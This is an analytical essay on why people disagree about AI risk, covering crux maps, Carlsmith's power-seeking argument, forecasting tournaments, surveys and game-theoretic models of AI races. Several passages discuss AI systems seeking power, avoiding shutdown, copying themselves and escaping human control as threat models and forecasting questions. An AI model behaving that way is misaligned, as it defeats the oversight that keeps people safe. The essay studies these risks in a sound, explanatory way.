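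## Do the frameworks show where people really disagree?

When two legislators disagree about a law on AI, a good framework should help them find out why. They could go through its questions in turn until they reached one they disagreed on. A question is a *crux* if its answer would change someone's view on a larger question. Researchers have mapped the cruxes in AI safety, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether people come to agree after arguing over them for weeks. Mostly they don't, and they disagree most about things people don't usually argue about.

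### Maps and chains

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a diagram of hypotheses that researchers disagree about when they try to make AI systems do what their overseers intend. Each hypothesis is a question, and arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from it to the scenarios and kinds of research that the answer supports. Two of the questions are whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent with goals or more like a collection of separate services, and whether AI's abilities will jump suddenly. A researcher who expects an agent and a jump sees little room for trial and error, so she may want something close to a proof of safety beforehand. If she expected separate services and gradual progress, she could plan to correct failures as they appeared.

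The arrows stand for "soft relations", not logical implications, so the diagram suggests where two people might differ but can't prove that they do. It works best for people who already agree about a great deal, because Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among safety researchers. One such premise is that people will use AI where mistakes can be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect companies to try out each system on minor jobs first, might well dispute it. A reader pointed out that the diagram covers accidents but not misuse, and has no box for whether AI researchers will be careful by default.

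Carlsmith's argument about AI that seeks power is a single chain of premises, with a probability for each. It concerns systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand what power would let them do. The researcher Rose Hadshar gives his figures for the first four premises, which concern the period up to 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
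3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of those in use will seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage (65%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 13.5%. His estimate for a full existential catastrophe by 2070 is lower, at 5%, because more has to go wrong after the fourth step.

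Some disagreements are easy to find in a chain like this. A critic who puts the third number at 5% and accepts the rest gets 1.7% for the four steps, and persuading her about that premise would bring her to Carlsmith's answer. But a critic who halves all four numbers gets 0.8%, and persuading him about any one premise would bring him up to 1.7%. His disagreement has no single crux, even though his estimate is further from Carlsmith's than hers is.

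Critics of such chains often object that the premises depend on each other. The multiplication is still correct if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, but people may estimate each one separately. Suppose two premises are each 50% likely, and the second is 90% likely if the first is true. The chance of both is 45%, but someone who judged them separately would multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%. Dependence can also make the combined chance lower than separate estimates imply. For example, if everyone could see that safe systems were much harder to build, companies might use fewer unsafe ones.

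Long chains of premises also tend to lower the final probability. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. Splitting a step in two shouldn't change the product, but it may if people hedge. Suppose someone gives a premise a 64% chance, then splits it into two equally likely steps. She should give each step 80%, but if she cautiously gives each 70%, the premise falls to 49%.

People who worry about AI can reply that survival also requires several things to go right. If there are five safeguards, each with an independent 80% chance of working, and survival requires all of them, the chance of survival is only about 33%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is about 99.97%. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each safeguard is to work and still disagree greatly about the danger, because one thinks all the safeguards are needed and the other thinks any one is enough.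 A list of premises with a probability beside each would not show this disagreement.

### Four months of argument

In 2022, the Institute put 169 superforecasters and experts into teams for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to human survival. The Institute paid for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. It can't yet score forecasts about 2100, so for the long-range questions it rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

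At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave 12% and the median superforecaster 2.13%. Karger and colleagues report that neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

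They think this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

Several participants blamed the format when they discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. They had argued mainly in written comments, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

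The Institute's next study dealt with some of these complaints. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The concerned group were all experts on the subject, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

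The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so the main reason they disagree probably isn't misunderstanding or a lack of live conversation.

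Such stubbornness is found in other fields too, where opponents also design studies together in *adversarial collaborations*. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars asked said their collaboration had shifted beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### A question worth a twentieth of the gap

The 22 participants also looked for short-term cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should close the gap by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%.

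A low figure is almost unavoidable when people disagree this much. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If a sceptic at 0.12% gives the METR finding a 10% chance, that finding can't raise his probability above 1.2%, because 10% of 1.2% is already 0.12%. Only something he considers very unlikely could move him to 10%. The 5% is therefore an average over possible results, and a startling one could still change a sceptic's mind a great deal.

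The most informative questions for the concerned group were about research on keeping AI under control, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The topics that fill most public arguments, such as AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many specific skills, were weak cruxes for both groups. One highly informative question for both was whether their own peers would change their minds.

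The two groups hardly disagreed about when AI would overtake people at most work. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045, a gap of about four centuries.

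The two groups' forecasts were also closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These outcomes include more than existential catastrophe, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, much of the apparent dispute over whether AI will be good or bad seems to be about how soon the bad might come.

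Hadshar reports survey answers that fit this reading. The survey followed the 2022 tournament and asked people to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070.

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

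Assuming an arrival date for AGI reduces the relative difference somewhat, and allowing another century reduces it much more. In percentage points, though, the gap grows from the first row to the last. The numbers are rough because only about two dozen experts answered. Also, the questions behind the last two rows weren't limited to outcomes caused by AI.

The groups also had different expectations about AI's goals, society's response and how hard it would be to kill everyone. These expectations rested on different starting points, with sceptics beginning from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the results thought this was a side effect of the positions, because anyone who predicts a break with history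 needs an argument, while a sceptic can point to history. Another replied that this explains why the arguments are long but doesn't make them more reliable, and that an argument that fails to persuade forecasters with good track records probably isn't good enough.

That point would be stronger if the forecasters' records covered this kind of question, but they come mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* suggests they are a poor guide here. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and members of both groups typically did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. People's accuracy was also uncorrelated with how much risk they saw by 2100.

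The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did. On average, experts had given a 24.6% probability to the results that AI systems reached on four tests of progress, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should have favoured the experts by nearly four to one after the Olympiad result alone. But the experts were further off on the cost of green hydrogen in 2024, which was $7.50 a kilogram. They had predicted $3.50, and superforecasters had predicted $4.50.

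Forecasters do not always underestimate AI, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a later survey were close on four of five tests and 20 points too low on the fifth, a cybersecurity test.

The experts' better record on AI is a reason to move towards their predicted dates. It is much weaker evidence for their view of the danger, because a system can win medals in mathematics whether or not it would harm anyone. The tournament's most and least worried participants also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators, so the results on those indicators can do little to show which group is right about the danger.

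### Do early dates go with bad expectations?

In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before a summit on existential security, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, far earlier than the 2026 expert panel's. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

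Within the group, people who expected AGI earlier tended to see a higher risk, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25. Differences in dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk (0.25 squared). Some of the rest may come from how the question was worded. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, and not necessarily a bad one.

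Even the weak correlation is hard to interpret, because these people attended the summit partly because of their views. Suppose that 200 people expect AGI early, 200 expect it late, and half of each group fear it. If everyone attends a summit except the 100 who expect AGI late and don't fear it, half of the attendees who expect it early fear it, and so do all of those who expect it late. Expecting AGI late is then correlated with fearing it among the attendees, even though the two are unrelated among the full 400.

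The real survey found a weak link in the opposite direction, so the link among people in general could be stronger than the survey suggests. Alternatively, the guest list could have produced the link, if the organisers invited a core of people who hold both views and a few outsiders who hold neither. One critic of the survey argued that the guests came largely from one cluster of opinion and had been sent influential memos to read beforehand. An organiser accepted part of this but thought that many guests had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

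A random sample wouldn't show cause and effect either. Expecting AGI soon may make people more afraid, because it leaves less time to prepare. Fear may make people pay more attention to signs of fast progress. Or something else, such as a willingness to trust long arguments, may cause both. On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did and were also more likely to expect a positive effect.

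When the leaders expected AGI did seem to matter for what they wanted to do next. On a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more), their average answer was +0.78 for preventing people from seizing power with AI and −0.14 for preventing a takeover by AI itself. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

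How dangerous people think AI is tells us little about how they would spend extra money. Those who see a 25% risk but would still cut back may think that other dangers get too little, since the question was about changes to current spending. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought AI extinction very unlikely. Yet when Hadshar and the Institute looked at how people would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, superforecasters gave AI the largest share, as the experts did.

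### Agreement until AGI arrives

In July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then helped the two teams write down the views they shared, and they published them in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

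Their long-range views are very different. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years.

Yet both camps agree that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually and leaves people other work to do, and that things won't be normal at all if strong AGI arrives within the next decade. Both also thought that AI might soon beat experts on most existing tests and might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. They agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people want, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also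 support outside audits and more technical expertise in government, which make sense on either view.

One of their shared forecasts, that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. People can dispute whether this was independent, since a person was involved, but few would have called it a normal year for mathematics. Because both camps made the forecast, its failure favours neither as much as it would have if only one had made it.

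Finding the crux between the two sides is harder than listing what they share. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, treats AI that improves itself as a crux and was surprised that they barely mention it. They say little about it because they think AI is limited by the time organisations and laws take to adapt, which a cleverer design wouldn't shorten. They also resist the timing question. When the *AI 2027* team asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they answer that such scenarios are only meaningful within the other side's worldview.

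The other side's list of differences is longer. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Two of the six concern whether people should give speculative risks a low priority and whether they should put off preparing for risks that aren't immediate. Because these two aren't forecasts, no test result could settle them on its own.

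*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In these terms, the two camps agree on many facts about current systems but differ mainly on a causal premise, whether a company could reach strong AGI inside its own laboratory or only through years of feedback from the outside world. The disagreement is also partly definitional, since Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together. Asking when AGI will arrive shows that the camps expect different dates, but not why. It might be better to ask them what slows AI down once it can do AI research.

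People can sometimes agree on what to do without finding the crux of their disagreement. In November 2026, Patel brought Kokotajlo together with the AI researcher Ege Erdil, expecting a debate (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference. If a plan is worth making whenever the chance is above, say, 10%, both should make it. According to Patel, they also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a good outcome is likely to need a global treaty.

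## What would have to be true for AI development to be a race?

Kokotajlo and Erdil's advice to stop antagonising China is useful only if governments have some choice about how fast to develop AI. Many people think they have none, because if one country or company slows down, a rival will build advanced AI first. This argument assumes that AI development is a race, which requires more than several organisations building AI quickly.

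In a race, the competitors want the same thing, everyone can recognise when one of them has reached it, there is a winner, and coming first is worth far more than coming second. Plenty of competition doesn't fit this description. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that there is no GDP race, because economic growth has no finish line.

Even when people are racing, it may not be in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines a group of chess champions playing aggressively in what looks like a chess tournament. If all the prizes are for draughts, their strategy is badly mistaken. She compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. So we need to test both whether AI development has the structure of a race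 and whether each competitor does best by going fast.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

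A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses

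*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

To see why they stop there, suppose both teams start at 0.8 and one cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, because its AI would have an 80% chance of being safe and it gets nothing if its rival wins, so the cut gains it 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 less likely to be safe, which loses it 0.005. The cut is worth making, so the other team makes one too. When both reach 0.5, the gain from another cut has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss, and neither team goes further. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what it would be if both had taken every precaution.

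The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and having more teams does too in all these cases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

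Surprisingly, knowledge also increases the danger in the model from "Racing to the Precipice". A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting a corner would change the result. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is limited to its lead divided by its enmity. If it leads by 0.1 and its enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Larger leads are safer, but on average the danger is still higher than if the two teams had known nothing.

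Adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In this case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model assumes a prize for coming first, so it can't show that AI development is a race. It also assumes that somebody will build the AI, since a team can go slowly but can't call the project off. It lets any team be completely safe by accepting a lower score, although nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence completely safe at any speed. It caps enmity at 1, which leaves out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

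Even with these assumptions, a race need not be reckless. If *µ* is 2 or more, two bitter enemies who know neither their own capability nor each other's will both take every precaution, because skimping on safety gains them too little. The danger of a race depends partly on the technology, particularly on how much time developers save by skipping safety work.

### What the case for racing assumes

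Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, but they begin by setting out what its supporters usually believe:

- *Feasibility*: developers can build AGI, or something about as powerful, soon.
- *A decisive prize*: whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.
- *High stakes*: a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
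- *A racing rival*: some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

Feasibility is the easiest condition to accept after the results of 2026, though forecasts still range from 2027 to the second half of the century. It doesn't favour racing in particular, because people who want to prohibit superintelligence also think that someone may soon be able to build it, which is part of why they want a prohibition.

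A decisive prize for the winner is much more doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, the advantage depends on the size of the gap, and reaching a particular level doesn't settle the contest. A country could reach AGI first and gain very little because its rival got there a few months later.

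Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) makes a similar argument from history. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electric power. The same is true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country without them couldn't make do with a slightly worse version. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber. A country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI, which could matter in a badly timed war, but it could usually copy the technology and catch up.

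AI companies have copied each other's advances quickly so far. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

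Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies spread slowly. A few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI needs huge numbers of such chips, so the speed of copying is good evidence that a lead in algorithms won't last, but weaker evidence that a lead in computing power won't. A rival that can't copy a system may still be able to steal it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies will soon be able to keep out a determined government. A rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

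Alexander made an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous. The start of that feedback loop would be something like a finish line. Suppose one country reaches it six months before another, and its research becomes ten times as fast. By the time the rival's research speeds up too, the leader has made as much progress as it would normally make in five years.

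The gap might not last even then. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, so a rival that enters the same loop later would start to catch up. To win for good, the leader would have to conquer its rival or threaten it with destruction while it was still ahead. They think politicians who talk about winning should say openly whether they mean this.

A fast takeoff also makes AI harder to control. Alexander wrote that if a system went from slightly above human level to godlike powers overnight, its makers would have no chance to correct it, and it would almost certainly not do what they wanted. He accused some supporters of racing of inconsistency, because they dismiss worries about control by saying AI is just another technology, but insist on winning a race that matters only if AI is more than that.

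That complaint is fair, but it leaves out takeoffs of intermediate speed. A takeoff that lasted a year might be fast enough to produce a decisive lead and slow enough for the leader to find and fix some faults. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, in which the main steps take months, are close to this. The case for racing is strongest at about this speed and weakens if the takeoff is much slower or much faster.

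If there is a decisive prize, it seems clear that a government should care who wins it, but Alexander partly disagreed. He thought a singularity would create so much wealth that any ruler who wasn't a sadist could let everyone live well, and that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet that standard. He argued that Xi put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with that much power. This offers little protection, because it depends on the character of one person and of whoever comes next. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale of enmity, Alexander is close to 0, and someone who would as soon risk extinction as submit to a foreign dictatorship is close to 1. They could disagree about whether to race even if they agreed on every technical question.

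A race requires a rival that is also racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think in 2025 that the United States and China were in a race to AGI, and the evidence on what each is pursuing is mixed. But a rival's plans can change, and believing in a race can create one. If one government speeds up to protect itself, the other may see a threat and speed up too, which seems to confirm what the first government feared.

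### Build or hold back?

An arms race is usually a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither built any. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asks whether AI development has the same payoffs.

In her arms race, each of two players has property worth 10, and building costs 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then changes the game so that if anyone builds, there is a chance that the AI destroys everything both players own. These are the payoffs to one player, "you":

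| Chance that AI destroys everything | Only you build | Both build | Neither builds | Only your rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | 9 | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | 0 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | 0 | −10 |

In the arms race, building is the better choice whether or not your rival builds (9 is better than 0, and −1 is better than −10). If building is certain to bring destruction, holding back is always better. In between, the best choice is to copy your rival. At a 50% chance of destruction, holding back is best if your rival holds back (0 against −1), and building is best if your rival builds (−6 against −10). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Two players who trust each other can both hold back, and neither gains by cheating.

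With these numbers, the game is an arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody should build. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. Under them, for example, the destruction of everything is no worse than being conquered.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from 2026, lets the harm from a disaster vary. If winning is worth *W*, a disaster costs *D*, and neither side loses anything while both hold back, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster is above

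*W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster must be at least 50% for the game to be a stag hunt. If it is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1% is enough. Several heads of AI companies have put the chance at 10% or more, so by their own estimates the game could well be a stag hunt. One reader replied that winning may be worth much more to a leader than this assumes, since it could mean living for centuries instead of dying of old age.

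In a stag hunt, both sides may still build, because each has to guess what the other will do. In Grace's 50% game, suppose you think your rival will build with probability *q*. Building then gives you −1 − 5*q* on average and holding back gives you −10*q*, so building is better when *q* is above 20%. Two governments that both want to stop will both go ahead if each thinks there is a one in four chance that the other will build. If the chance of destruction were 60%, each would hold back unless it thought the other was more likely than not to build.

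Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also end up with a stag hunt. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff for mutual racing because it risks catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because the decisive prize is doubtful. After both changes, racing is still never worse than holding back. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint, arguing that cooperation and perhaps deterrence would make it safer. Their case therefore relies on agreements that countries can check and enforce. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest, but in their final table a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. They say no rival is certain to race, and take no position on what to do if one were.

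These games also treat the two players as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one country be ahead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains and how large the lead is. Both countries may pause, both may race, or each may do whatever it expects the other to do. In a fourth result, which the paper calls subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, and the country behind takes the opportunity to speed up. The pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level.

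Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The paper argues that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, but subversion is a problem for anyone who wants the leader to stop first and hope that others follow.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. Countries tend to speed up when the benefit of being first outweighs the risk they perceive. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so refusing to build it at all isn't an option.

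### The strongest case for racing

The best argument for racing assumes that a rival won't stop. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, and the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. But if an AGI can take control as soon as it runs, building it and using it are the same act, and a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash also thinks no government could enforce a treaty against building AGI.

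Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this case mathematically. Tan finds that once a winner-takes-all race has begun, the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect whether competitors slow down, because everyone suffers the disaster whoever causes it.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose your rival will certainly build, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs you *D*. If there is no disaster, holding back means that the rival dominates you, which is worth −1. Joining the race gives you an even chance of winning 1 or losing 1, which is worth 0 on average. So:

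- holding back: 0.9 × (−1) − 0.1 × *D*
- racing: 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × *D*

The disaster appears in both lines and cancels out, so racing is better by 0.9 whether *D* is 10 or 10,000. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors deploy AGI even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. A larger possible disaster widens this region because it makes more deployments harmful without stopping any of them. For the same reason, Tan expects that smaller disasters along the way won't slow anyone down.

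This explains how sensible people could do something terrible, but the disaster cancels out of the comparison only if joining the race doesn't make it more likely. If joining does make it more likely, the size of the disaster matters even though the rival never stops. Suppose that having both sides race leaves less time for safety and raises the risk from 10% to 12%. Racing is still better if *D* is 10 (−1.2 against −1.9), but holding back is better if *D* is 100 (−10.9 against −12).

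Grace gives an example in which restraint helps. Your opponent puts everything into speed. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of destroying the world and another 7% chance of fixing a mediocre future in place. If you put everything into safety, your chance of coming first falls from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work carries over to your opponent. In her model, your best choice is to work only on safety, because making the winner safer matters more to you than the chance of winning. She warns that such models are flawed and that their results change with the numbers, but Tan's result depends just as heavily on the assumption that safety work benefits only the side that does it.

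Tan doesn't recommend racing either, and proposes two ways to close the suicide region. The first is for governments to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the damage, so that both sides would no longer bear it equally. Tan argues that liability would deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after an extinction, because developers can't know beforehand whether people would survive a failure. The second is for the competitors to agree to share the prize, which would make coming second less frightening.

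In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that any treaty would be unstable in the early stages of superintelligence, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. He therefore wanted the United States to get well ahead, so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate from a stronger position.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to the idea that a comfortable lead makes the winner safer. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a leader with a lead of 0.8 chooses 0.8. But the model assigns leads at random, whereas a real country has to create its lead while its rival tries to do the same. If it gets ahead by skipping precautions, it will need some of the lead to go back and take them. Aschenbrenner's argument works better for measures that slow a rival down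 without making a country's own work less careful, provided the rival doesn't respond by taking more risks.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races could lose to its rival, cause a war, or lose control of the AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. In the third case, everyone loses, including the country that came first.

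The combined risks of war and loss of control should discourage even a country that is likely to win. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of causing a war that ruins both countries and, if there is no war, a 15% chance of ending in loss of control. A country with a 60% chance of beating its rival if neither happens then has a 46% chance of winning safely, a 31% chance of being overtaken and a 23% chance of ruin. These figures are invented, and Rendall and colleagues don't offer any.

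An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Racing countries might hand more military decisions to machines, perhaps even whether to launch nuclear weapons, which would leave less time to defuse a crisis. Spies can't measure an AI's abilities the way they can count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A country might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures that would protect these weapons, but a government that believed it was possible might still be quick to fire in a crisis.

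Rendall and colleagues don't think a preventive attack is likely at present. Politicians tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction, and few would attack a nuclear power to prevent something they don't believe in. The same disbelief makes them careless about losing control of AI. Convincing them that superintelligence is real could therefore make them more careful but also make an attack more likely, unless they hear about the risk of losing control at the same time as the promise of dominance.

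In reply to Aschenbrenner, the paper argues that his plan depends on too many things going right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack from China, then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. It would also have to want a safety agreement once it no longer needed one, and avoid producing a dictator of its own. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China may not yet have joined. They also mention proposals to develop kinds of AI that favour defenders over attackers. They admit, as Plan A does, that better algorithms could eventually make restrictions impossible to enforce.

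There is little reason to take risks to get AGI first unless it would give its owner a decisive advantage. But that advantage would also give a rival a strong reason to attack before the leader succeeds, if the rival can see that success is close. The healthy lead Aschenbrenner describes would give the United States more time for safety work, but it would also give China more warning.

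## Are companies and countries running the same race?

Game theorists who model an AI race usually assume that the players want the same prize, but whether the United States, China and their companies do is a question of fact. The White House set out the American government's aim in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. The plan opens with a quotation from President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, and its introduction compares the contest to the space race.

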